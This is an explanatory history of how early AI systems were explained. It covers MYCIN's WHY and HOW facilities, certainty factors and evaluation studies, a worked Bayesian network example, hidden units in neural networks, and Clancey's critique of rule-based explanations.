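# How researchers explained expert systems, Bayesian networks and early neural networks, and how deep learning changed the questions

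## Three kinds of system and what it means to explain them

Explanation in artificial intelligence means telling people how a computer program reached its answer, or why the answer deserves belief. Serious work on it began with the medical advice programs of the 1970s. Most early methods were developed for three kinds of system: programs that apply hand-written rules, Bayesian networks, which compute probabilities, and neural networks, which adjust themselves to fit examples. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) gives several reasons for wanting such explanations: a user has to decide whether to act on the advice, a student may hope to learn from it, and a programmer may be looking for a faulty inference.

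At its simplest, explaining a system means answering the question "why did the program give that answer?" A rule-based program can print the rules it applied. A Bayesian network provides a diagram of which variables influence which, and a probability that changed when the observations were entered. A neural network can provide a complete and correct list of numbers, but the questioner can learn almost nothing from the list alone.

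### Rules and the program that applies them

A production rule is an if-then statement that a person has written. Suppose someone walks home at night and wants to know, before trying the door, whether the rest of the family is out. Two rules might do:

- Rule 1: if there is barking from the yard, then the dog is outside.
- Rule 2: if the porch light is on and the dog is outside, then the family is out.

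An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying stored knowledge to a case. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, divides such a system into the rules, a data base that includes the facts of the case, and a rule interpreter, which tries the rules and adds their conclusions to the data base. The interpreter can work backwards from a goal, which in this example is to determine whether the family is out. Rule 2 has a conclusion about that, so the interpreter checks its two conditions in turn. No rule has a conclusion about the porch light, so the program asks the user, who answers yes. Rule 1 has a conclusion about the dog, so the interpreter checks that rule's condition by asking the user about barking. The user answers yes again, and the interpreter records that the dog is outside, by rule 1, and then that the family is out, by rule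 2.

If the user now asks why, the system can list those steps in reverse order. The family is out, by rule 2, because the light is on and the dog is outside. The dog is outside, by rule 1, because the user reported barking. This explanation takes little work to produce because the interpreter has already gone through the steps, and the rules are already close to English because a person wrote them and chose the words.

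The toy example also shows that plain rules handle partial evidence badly. If the yard is silent, rule 1 does not apply and the program reaches no conclusion, although a lit porch is surely some evidence. Many working systems, including MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, gave each rule a number for its strength. Bayesian networks include uncertainty from the start.

### Variables, arrows and probabilities

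A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows between them and a set of probabilities, from which one can compute the probability of any variable after observing others. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting variable. The example of the walk home comes from *Bayesian Networks without Tears* (Charniak, 1991), whose network has five true-or-false variables. Arrows run from "family out" to "light on" and "dog out", from "bowel problem" (the second reason for finding the dog in the yard) to "dog out", and from "dog out" to "hear bark".

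As Charniak explains, the builder must then give a prior probability to each variable with no incoming arrow. Every other variable needs a probability for each combination of values of its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point at it.

| Variable | Condition | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Family out | none | 0.15 |
| Bowel problem | none | 0.01 |
| Light on | family out | 0.60 |
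| Light on | family home | 0.05 |
| Dog out | family out, bowel problem | 0.99 |
| Dog out | family out, no bowel problem | 0.90 |
| Dog out | family home, bowel problem | 0.97 |
| Dog out | family home, no bowel problem | 0.30 |
| Hear bark | dog out | 0.70 |
| Hear bark | dog in | 0.01 |

Ten numbers are enough. A table giving every combination of the five variables its own probability would have 2⁵, or 32, entries, and for n variables it would have 2ⁿ, which soon becomes unmanageable. The network avoids the big table by multiplying small ones. Writing each variable by its initial,

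P(f, b, d, h, l) = P(f) × P(b) × P(d | f, b) × P(h | d) × P(l | f),

where the bar means "given".

Before any observation the probability that the family is out is 0.15. Suppose the light is on. Bayes' rule compares the two ways in which that could happen:

(0.15 × 0.60) / (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.1325 ≈ 0.68.

Barking requires an extra step because it depends on whether the dog is out, which in turn depends partly on whether the family is out. Averaging over the bowel problem, the dog is out with probability 0.90 if the family is out and 0.31 if it is home. The probability of hearing a bark is then 0.63 if the family is out and 0.22 if it is home. Hearing one raises the probability that the family is out from 0.68 to 0.86, while hearing none would lower it from 0.68 to 0.50. The network therefore treats the absence of barking as evidence, whereas the rule-based program drew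 no conclusion from it.

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, describes how an expert builds such a network. For each new variable, the expert names the others that directly influence it and estimates how strongly, without having to think about the rest of the diagram. The pattern of influences holds even if these estimates are rough. Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, note that a program can instead learn the numbers from data, much as a neural network learns its weights, and can sometimes learn the arrows too.

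The arrows describe the house, the dog and the light, not a train of thought. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, counts this as an advantage, since a model of the environment can answer many different questions about it. But Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, point out that because the computation follows the laws of probability and doesn't try to imitate a human reasoner, its conclusions are harder to explain than those of a program that does. For example, the network averages over the possible states of the dog's digestion, which few people would do when they see the porch light on.

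### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple, connected units. In the simplest version, each unit multiplies each input by a number called the connection's weight, adds the results, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold.

Some staircase lamps have a switch at each end of the stairs and are on when exactly one switch is up. No choice of weights lets a single output unit, with one connection from each switch, predict whether such a lamp is on. When both switches are down, the total input is zero and the unit must stay off, so its threshold can't be negative. Either switch alone must turn the unit on, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly turns on when both switches are up.

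Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used this problem, called exclusive-or, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* to show the need for hidden units, which sit between input and output. One hidden unit that turns on only when both switches are up is enough. It has a weight of 1 from each switch and a threshold of 1.5. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each switch, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5. Its total is 0 with no switch up, 1 with one switch up, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both up, so the lamp lights only when exactly one switch is up.

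A different hidden unit works equally well. With its threshold lowered to 0.5, the unit comes on when at least one switch is up. If the output takes −1 from each switch and +2 from the hidden unit, the totals are again 0, 1 and 0. Someone who sees only the switches and the output can't tell whether the network has a hidden unit for "both" or one for "either".

Here a person picked the weights. In practice training picks them, and the method that made this workable for hidden units was backpropagation, which the same three authors set out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. Training starts from small random weights and goes round a loop:

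1. In the forward pass, the network computes its outputs for an example, layer by layer.
2. The procedure compares each output y with the desired output d. The total error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², summed over output units and examples.
3. In the backward pass, it works out how much E would change with each weight. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus, so that each hidden unit's share of the error comes from the units it feeds.
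4. It changes every weight by −ε ∂E/∂w, a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

The examples determine what the input and output units stand for, but not what the hidden units stand for, whose states, in the 1986 paper's words, "are not specified by the task". Whether a hidden unit ends up representing "both", "either" or something with no short description depends on the initial weights and how training changes them.

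### Who names the parts

The three kinds of system differ in how much of their content people have named, and this difference has largely shaped the history of explanation. In a rule-based program, people write the knowledge and name everything in it. In a Bayesian network, they usually name the variables, even where a program learns the numbers from data. In a neural network, people name the inputs and outputs, and training sets everything in between, which is left unnamed.

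Bayesian networks can also contain variables that have no name. The second half of Pearl's 1986 paper gives a procedure for adding such auxiliary variables, or "hidden causes", to account for patterns among the observed ones. Explaining a part of a system therefore depends more on where the part came from than on which kind of system it belongs to.

Turing (1950) saw the consequence before any of these systems existed. He wrote that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. In *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Bau (2024) rightly takes the remark as an early statement of the problem of interpreting learned systems. Turing himself used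 the teacher's ignorance as part of his reply to an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

MYCIN dates from the 1970s, and Scott and colleagues first published their account of its explanations in 1977. Pearl proposed a method for updating probabilities in tree-shaped networks in 1982, and both his longer paper and the backpropagation papers appeared in 1986. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, beat its competitors at recognising objects in images, and deep networks became central to the field. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues write in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that interest in explanation subsided along with expert systems after the mid-1980s and revived with the recent successes of machine learning. This is a fair description of how much attention explanation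 received, but research continued in the interval, and their own references include a 1995 paper on explaining trained networks.

### Evidence, model and reasoning

Even when every part of a system has a name, a request to explain the system can mean several things. Lacave and Díez distinguish explanations of the evidence, the model and the reasoning, and Charniak's house example illustrates the differences.

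Explaining the evidence means finding a state of the unobserved variables that would account for the observations, a kind of inference researchers call abduction. Given a lit porch and a barking dog, the most probable complete explanation is that the family is out and the dog is outside and healthy, with a probability of 0.85. The next most probable, at 0.13, is that the family is home and the dog is outside and healthy.

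Explaining the model means showing what the system contains, whether or not there is a case to decide. The table of ten probabilities does this, and so would a sentence such as "when the family is out, the light is usually on". Explaining the reasoning means showing how these particular observations led to the figure of 0.86. Lacave and Díez also include here explanations of why an expected conclusion failed to appear and what would have followed from other observations, such as a silent yard.

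These meanings are easy to confuse. "The family is out" explains the light, but not why the program chose that explanation. Southwick illustrates the same distinction with a dog that comes in soaking wet. Rain explains the wet dog, while an account of how somebody arrived at the idea of rain explains their reasoning. When Lacave and Diez (2004) turned to rule-based programs in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, they stopped counting explanations of the evidence as an explanation facility, reasoning that producing hypotheses is the main purpose of such a program.

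### Traces and justifications

An account of a program's reasoning can be a trace or a justification. A trace records the steps the program took to reach its conclusion. A justification gives the reason a rule or step is sensible. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, defines it as the rationale behind the link that a rule makes between hypotheses. In Southwick's example, a program concludes that an engine is dead because its fuel filter is clogged. The trace is that the user reported spluttering and a rule connects spluttering with the filter. The justification is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. The rule doesn't mention petrol, and the program works without that information. Clancey found that MYCIN could describe its steps but held no justifications for them, because the people who wrote its rules had seen no need to record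 them.

A program with the rule "if it is Tuesday, then the family is out" could accurately trace every step of a worthless inference. A program can also give a sound justification that played no role in its computation.

The same gap exists in Charniak's network. A reader can follow the arithmetic from 0.15 to 0.86 line by line without learning why the light is on 60% of the time when the family is out. Such a figure may come from data, published studies or somebody's judgement, but the network itself does not record which.

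A neural network's trace is easy to record but can be hard to interpret. With both switches up, the hidden unit in the first lamp network received 2, exceeded its threshold of 1.5 and came on; the output received 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stayed off. We can understand this trace only because the hidden unit already had a name, "both". After training, the same kind of record is available for every unit in the network, but without names. Justifying a weight's value is even harder. The only justification available from the training procedure is that changes in this direction reduced the error on the examples. This correctly describes where the number came from, but it is not the kind of reason a mechanic could give for suspecting the fuel filter.

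## MYCIN and the first program explanations, 1973–1984

MYCIN advised physicians on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. A group at Stanford University wrote it in the 1970s, first for blood infections and then for meningitis. Physicians often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to reason from partial evidence. It used production rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collected the project's papers and added chapters on what had worked and what hadn't.

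### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

The group wanted MYCIN to explain itself from early on, but nobody could later remember when the idea first came up. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, one of the book's retrospective chapters, the explanations began with a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, who described MYCIN in his dissertation, added a command called RULE. If someone typed it when MYCIN asked a question, the program printed the LISP code for the rule that had prompted the question. At the weekly meetings, people saw that the same rule in English would give a physician part of the reason for the question. They attached English phrases to the parts of the rules so that RULE could print translations. MYCIN could explain no more than this when the group's first journal article appeared in 1973.

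An essay by Gorry, published at about the same time, persuaded the group to go further. Gorry had worked at M.I.T. on a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs the probabilities and values of possible outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought decision analysis was too limited for the whole of kidney disease. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, he wrote, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions". They had to see the steps and facts behind a conclusion, in medical terms, so that they could correct any errors. They also needed an easy way to find out what the program contained on a given subject. The RULE command fell well short of this because it showed only a single rule, not the chain it belonged to.

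Randall Davis, who joined the project during this period, replaced the RULE command with WHY. A user could type WHY repeatedly to move up from the current question to the program's overall goal. His HOW command traced a conclusion back down to its grounds. Carli Scott, then a master's student, extended a separate facility that answered questions typed in English. The collaboration led to a paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977). *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* argued that both experts and people seeking advice would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions.

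### Rules, templates and the history tree

MYCIN worked backwards from goals, like the program in the house example. It asked the user when no rule could settle a condition, except that for laboratory results it asked before trying the rules. For each property of an organism, such as its shape or identity, it had a list of the rules that could conclude something about it. It didn't stop at the first rule that succeeded, because several rules might each contribute some evidence.

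This procedure is called backward chaining. It meant that MYCIN asked each question to test a rule, and tested each rule in pursuit of a goal. The group had chosen it largely to avoid having to interpret free English. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that the program would have had to do so if physicians could begin by describing the patient. Because MYCIN asked all the questions itself, it could get by with answers of one or two words.

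The translation into English depended on the rules having few kinds of parts. Scott and colleagues put the number of these building blocks, or primitives, at 60. Rule 009, for example, applies to an organism that is round and gram-negative, the gram stain being a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups. Its conclusion in LISP is

`(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`

A template for CONCLUDE specifies what belongs in each position: the organism, the property, the value, the certainty of the rule's conditions and the strength of the rule, here 0.8 written in thousandths. With the template, MYCIN could translate the line into an English sentence saying that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for *Neisseria*. It could also find every rule that might identify an organism as *Neisseria* by taking the list of rules about identity and keeping those with NEISSERIA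 in the value position. MYCIN could explain a new rule made from the standard parts without extra work by the person who added it.

During a consultation, MYCIN also built a record that the group called the history tree. Each node represented a goal and recorded whether the program had asked the user about it, which rules it had tried, which had succeeded and why the others had failed. If a rule needed another goal, MYCIN placed that goal beneath the first one.

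Small procedures called specialists each used the templates and the tree to answer one type of question. The tree recorded what had happened in a particular run. MYCIN did not examine the code of its rule interpreter, so the programmers built into each specialist the information it needed about how the interpreter worked, for instance that only the conclusion of a rule can establish a fact. They would have had to revise this information if they changed the interpreter.

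### A consultation, from question 15

Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which MYCIN has already asked 14 questions. Question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY instead of answering.

MYCIN restates the request in full to show how it was interpreted, then replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN adds that the same rule gives weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and ends the reply with the rule's number, 037.

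To produce this, the program only had to go one step up the history tree. The current goal was to find out where the patient caught the infection, the goal above it was to determine the category, and Rule 037 connected the two. MYCIN then separated the rule's settled conditions from the one still open.

The user types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. The next goal up is identifying the organism, and rule 003 connects the category to that goal. MYCIN has already established one of the rule's conditions, that the blood culture came from a normally sterile site. If the organism also shares certain properties with at least one known member of its category, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that each matching member is the organism's identity.

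MYCIN numbers the lines of its replies so that the user can ask about any of them. The user can type HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. Rule 027 had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen), and MYCIN had accepted the first. If the user types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN answers that the user supplied it in reply to question 11.

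*Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, describes the method as unwinding a stack of goals and concedes that it makes "a minimal explanation system". The replies were only as clear as the rules, so a user who followed this whole exchange would learn that the place of infection bears on the category, but not why. Clancey later based his criticism of the rules on such gaps.

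After MYCIN had given its advice, the user could type questions in ordinary English. The program matched them against about 50 patterns, using a dictionary of some 1,400 words, and passed each to the routine for that type of question. Questions about what had not happened were harder to answer, because the history tree held no record of rules that MYCIN never tried. When a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the program looked for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. It found Rule 033, which required a round organism, and this one was already known to be a rod. Another user asked why MYCIN hadn't used Rule 112. The program answered that doing so would have been circular and offered to print the chain of reasoning. MYCIN needed the organism's identity to find its category, and had been looking for the category in order to find the identity.

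These answers could still fail to address what the user meant to ask. MYCIN did not keep track of the conversation, so users had to name the subject in every question. When the group studied unsatisfactory replies in 1979 and 1980, they found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew.

### Correcting the rules with TEIRESIAS

Davis developed WHY and HOW in his thesis work on TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct a set of rules. An expert ran a case and, if they disagreed with the result, used the explanation to find a rule that was wrong or missing. It was hard to decide which rule was at fault, and TEIRESIAS left that decision largely to the expert. Its explanations came close to what Gorry had asked for, because they were meant to help people change the program.

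TEIRESIAS also summarized what groups of rules had in common, in what Davis called rule models. For example, the model for *Pseudomonas* recorded that most rules identifying it used the site of the culture, the gram stain and the organism's shape, and that the last two tended to appear together. These rule models helped when an expert added a rule, and MYCIN also used them to answer general questions about how it identified an organism.

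The builders hoped such tools would let experts work without a programmer's help, but concluded that this was probably realistic only for very simple subjects. For harder subjects, a "knowledge engineer" still had to turn what the expert said into rules.

### Certainty factors

The numbers in MYCIN's replies are certainty factors. As Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, defines them, they run from −1, for a hypothesis that the evidence has disproved, to 1, for one known to be correct. Zero means that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances out. To obtain the numbers, the group in effect asked physicians how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew that the rule's conditions held. For supporting evidence e and hypothesis h, this is roughly

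(P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

or the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. In Charniak's house example, the porch light raised the probability that the family was out from 0.15 to 0.68, which corresponds to a certainty factor of about 0.62.

If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as

x + y(1 − x).

Two rules that support the same conclusion with certainty factors of 0.8 and 0.5 give a combined factor of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The first rule leaves a doubt of 0.2, and the second removes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

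Uncertainty in a rule's conditions also weakened its conclusion. MYCIN multiplied the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's own certainty factor. In the consultation above, it had concluded with certainty 0.8 that the organism was facultative. Even if the other conditions were certain, Rule 037 would support Enterobacteriaceae at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The 0.8 that MYCIN printed in reply to WHY was the strength of the rule, not the certainty of the conclusion.

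Evidence against a hypothesis caused trouble at first. MYCIN added up the support and the opposition separately and subtracted one from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the example of eight or nine favourable rules that together reach 0.999. One opposing rule of strength 0.8 brought the total down to 0.199, and since MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, a single objection could wipe out all the support. From about 1977 the program used a formula by Bill van Melle for factors of opposite sign:

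(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)).

The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or just over 0.99.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's advice depended on the exact factors in its rules by rerunning ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to coarser scales. When they divided the range from 0 to 1 into five steps, the list of likely organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. With only two steps, so that every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The advice evidently did not depend on finely tuned numbers. Part of this stability came from medicine itself, because one drug often works against many organisms.

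The numbers posed a more serious problem for explanation because most of them combined how likely a conclusion was with how dangerous it would be to ignore. The rule about infected burns gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, which is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A physician who read "strongly suggestive evidence" could not tell how much of the figure reflected probability and how much reflected danger. The model also drew objections from probability theory, beginning with Adams's 1976 analysis, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman and Shortliffe, later set out the model's limits.

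### Good advice, but no place on the wards

The group formally tested MYCIN's advice three times. In the first two studies, which *The Problem of Evaluation* describes, infectious disease specialists reviewed 15 cases of blood infection and approved of about 75% of the advice. Nobody could say whether 75% was good, because there was no comparable figure for human experts. The specialists also knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard.

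*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician unacquainted with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in infectious disease, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from summaries of the cases. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions judged them all without knowing who had written each one, or that some came from a program.

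The judges found MYCIN's prescription acceptable in 52 of 80 judgements, or 65%. The faculty averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, while the resident scored 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN was also one of five prescribers whose treatment covered the responsible organism in every treatable case. It led the best faculty member by only two judgements out of 80, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The judges also disagreed a good deal with one another. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin. The other four judges would have added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

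Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number, although the cases were varied and hard. The study also concerned only the choice of drugs. The judges saw prescriptions but no explanations, so the study did not test whether WHY and HOW helped anyone.

MYCIN never entered routine use in patient care, and the group never ran its planned hospital trial. The builders gave mostly practical reasons. Physicians were generally satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics and felt no need for help. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results already on other Stanford computers. When the shared machine was busy, this could take 30 minutes to an hour. Computers able to run the program were expensive, and its knowledge covered too few kinds of infection. Two of the project's physicians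 were leaving, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in designing a better system. Development stopped in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of the advice out of date.

Nothing in this list is clearly a failure of explanation. *Major Lessons* does acknowledge that MYCIN's "window" on its reasoning was too narrow for a physician to see quickly why it reasoned as it did, but a busy doctor would probably have given up on the program long before typing WHY. The group's next system, ONCOCIN, gave advice on cancer chemotherapy. Its designers made it replace a form that physicians already had to fill in by hand, and using it took five to seven minutes at the terminal. It was in limited use at a Stanford clinic from May 1981.

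### What physicians said they wanted

Through the 1970s the builders were convinced that physicians would reject a program that couldn't explain itself. They couldn't prove this without a clinical trial, so in 1980 they asked physicians directly. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, reports the answers of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing and filled in the questionnaire before attending. The other 61, who did not attend, were Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians from the surrounding community.

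One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of a consultation program. Respondents rated each from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). The table shows eight of the demands.

| The program should... | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
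| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

Explanation ranked first, but the survey didn't measure whether physicians cared more about explanation than about accuracy. The statement about diagnosis requires a program that is *never* wrong, and a physician who consults fallible colleagues every week might well reject that requirement while caring very much about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe conclude only that physicians would accept a program as good as a human expert, provided that it could also explain itself and interact well. The larger standard deviations show that physicians' opinions varied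 widely about errors and less about explanation.

The rest of the survey showed less hostility to computers than many people had assumed. On average, the physicians accepted between five and six of eight proposed medical uses, though surgeons were the most reluctant. They expected some increase in government control and in the cost of care, but did not think consultation programs would reduce the need for specialists. Half of those who attended the tutorial completed the questionnaire again afterwards. Learning what such programs could do had made them more demanding, and their average score for all 15 demands had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, though the order of importance had not changed.

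The respondents were stating wishes, not choosing between real programs, and they weren't a cross-section of American physicians. The first group had volunteered for a course on computers in medicine. In the second, only 61 of the 149 people approached (41%) replied, and all had some connection with Stanford. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect very different results nationally but admitted that they couldn't generalise with certainty. The survey is decent evidence that these physicians thought explanation important, but it can't show that explanations would have made them use MYCIN.

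### Five reasons to explain

By 1984 the builders were giving five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

Understanding came first because a system's maintainers and users both need to know what it contains and how it reaches its conclusions. Explanations had their best record in debugging, which was the original purpose of the RULE command. Programmers and medical experts both kept using them to find faulty rules.

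MYCIN had mixed results as a teaching tool. Its builders thought that people who learned something from a program would come back to it, and at first they expected students to learn medicine by running cases and asking WHY. This proved too passive to be efficient. When the group wrote a separate teaching program around MYCIN's rules, they found that the rules alone didn't give students a coherent picture of the subject.

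Acceptance and persuasion are closely related, but acceptance concerns the system as a whole and persuasion concerns a particular conclusion. People who have followed a system's reasoning on several test cases and found it sensible are more likely to trust it on a new one. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, so they have to understand the grounds for a conclusion and may sometimes need convincing. An explanation might convince a physician even if the program had reached its answer in some other way, but a programmer looking for a bad rule needs to see the rule the program actually used. MYCIN's builders had little cause to worry about this difference, because WHY and HOW gave programmers and physicians the same rules.

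## Why a record of the rules was not enough, 1979–1995

WHY and HOW showed users the rules that MYCIN had applied. This was enough for people who already knew why the rules were sensible, but medical students did not. In the late 1970s William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, wrote GUIDON, a tutoring program that taught from MYCIN's rules. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reports his surprise at how little the explanations could do for a student. The project had looked like routine engineering, because the rules and the means of explaining them already existed.

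### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

Clancey had run into the problem himself before he tried to teach anyone. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls an essay he wrote in 1975, a few months after joining the project, about a single MYCIN rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He knew what every word meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

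In the version he published in 1983, the rule covers patients under eight. If a physician asks why MYCIN has rejected tetracycline for a six-year-old, the only reason it can give is that the patient is under eight. The medical reason is that the drug settles in growing bone and discolours the child's permanent teeth, and physicians avoid drugs with such effects. The rule links the child's age directly to the decision. Its author could leave out the steps in between because they are the same for every child, so the program never has to test them and prescribes just as well without them.

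People who act on a rule may still need the reasons it leaves out. Someone who has only the rule against giving tetracycline to young children can't tell whether the drug kills them or stains their teeth. A physician who knows that it stains their teeth may decide to break the rule when an infection threatens a child's life. Clancey also describes an outbreak that the rules didn't cover. *Coccidioides*, an organism that people normally encountered by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley, began causing meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area after freak winds carried it there. An expert could make sense of these cases because the organism was causing disease in the usual way and only its route was new, but MYCIN could reason only from its rules.

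Deciding how many of the missing steps to add is hard, because the account of tetracycline can continue into how the drug binds to bone, and from there into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches an idea they already hold. The tetracycline explanation can stop at blackened teeth because few readers need to be told why people don't want them. For rules about the causes of infection, the familiar idea is that an organism enters the body, travels to some site, multiplies there and produces symptoms.

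He wrote a small program to try this out on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated the evidence in each rule as one or more steps of the story. For a rule linking alcoholism to meningitis caused by *Diplococcus*, the program's explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

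Many rules need much less explanation than this. The rule that a male patient is not pregnant rests on a fact that a program could simply state. Rules that identify an organism from laboratory results rest on the known properties of its class. Clancey found that the causal rules were the ones that needed a longer explanation.

The group also couldn't recover the missing reasons just by asking the experts. Physicians often couldn't explain why a rule they followed was correct, or gave a reason so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been using it. Some of the reasons they had learned were false. Medical teachers had long told students that bacteria eat glucose, so that they would remember to suspect bacteria when the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is low in sugar. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember the link.

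### Questions in the order someone typed the rules

A student who watches a consultation also wants to know why the questions come in a particular order. A physician who asks about alcoholism before steroids may be revealing a suspicion, but the order of MYCIN's questions often had no medical meaning. If several rules could contribute to the same goal, the program tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 mentioned alcoholism and Rule 543 mentioned steroids. It also went through all the rules about the type of meningitis in sequence, without ever deciding to consider bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis. Because this order was, in Clancey's words, "fixed, but completely arbitrary", no explanation program could have found a medical reason for it.

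The order of conditions *within* a rule did matter. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. Swapping the two conditions would not change the rule's logic, but MYCIN asks a question whenever it lacks a fact, so checking age first keeps it from asking whether a small child drinks. Rule 543 establishes that the patient has meningitis before it asks whether the meningitis is bacterial, so the program moves from the general to the particular. The people who wrote the rules had reasons for these arrangements but recorded only the arrangements. A WHY answer looked the same whether the order was deliberate or accidental, so students could not tell which arrangements reflected sensible diagnostic habits.

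### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into what he called strategy, structure and support. He illustrated them with Rule 543: if a patient with bacterial meningitis takes steroids, the infection may be caused by *E. coli* or two similar organisms.

Support is the justification for the rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Structure is the set of categories that relates the rule to others. Taking steroids is one way of becoming a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences, and *E. coli* is one of the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Strategy is the plan for applying the rule, in this case to look for anything that widens the range of possible causes. This advice doesn't mention steroids or infection, and a physician could follow it when diagnosing many other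 diseases.

MYCIN already had a way to state strategy. Randall Davis had introduced meta-rules, which are rules about the order in which to try other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule favoured trying the rules that mentioned Enterobacteriaceae before those that mentioned the bacteria called gram-positive rods. Clancey thought the meta-rules had the same flaw as the original rules. This one combined a general principle, to consider common causes first, with a medical fact, that Enterobacteriaceae are the more common cause of pelvic infections, without stating either.

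NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN that was under way by the autumn of 1979, separated diagnostic strategy, which it held in meta-rules, from medical knowledge. Under one meta-rule, the program pursued any unusual causes of the current hypothesis. This rule came after a similar one for common causes. When the hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up "unusual causes" in its classification of diseases, found gram-negative rods listed there and began to investigate them. A low white blood cell count would have been relevant, but NEOMYCIN first asked the broader question of whether the patient was a compromised host.

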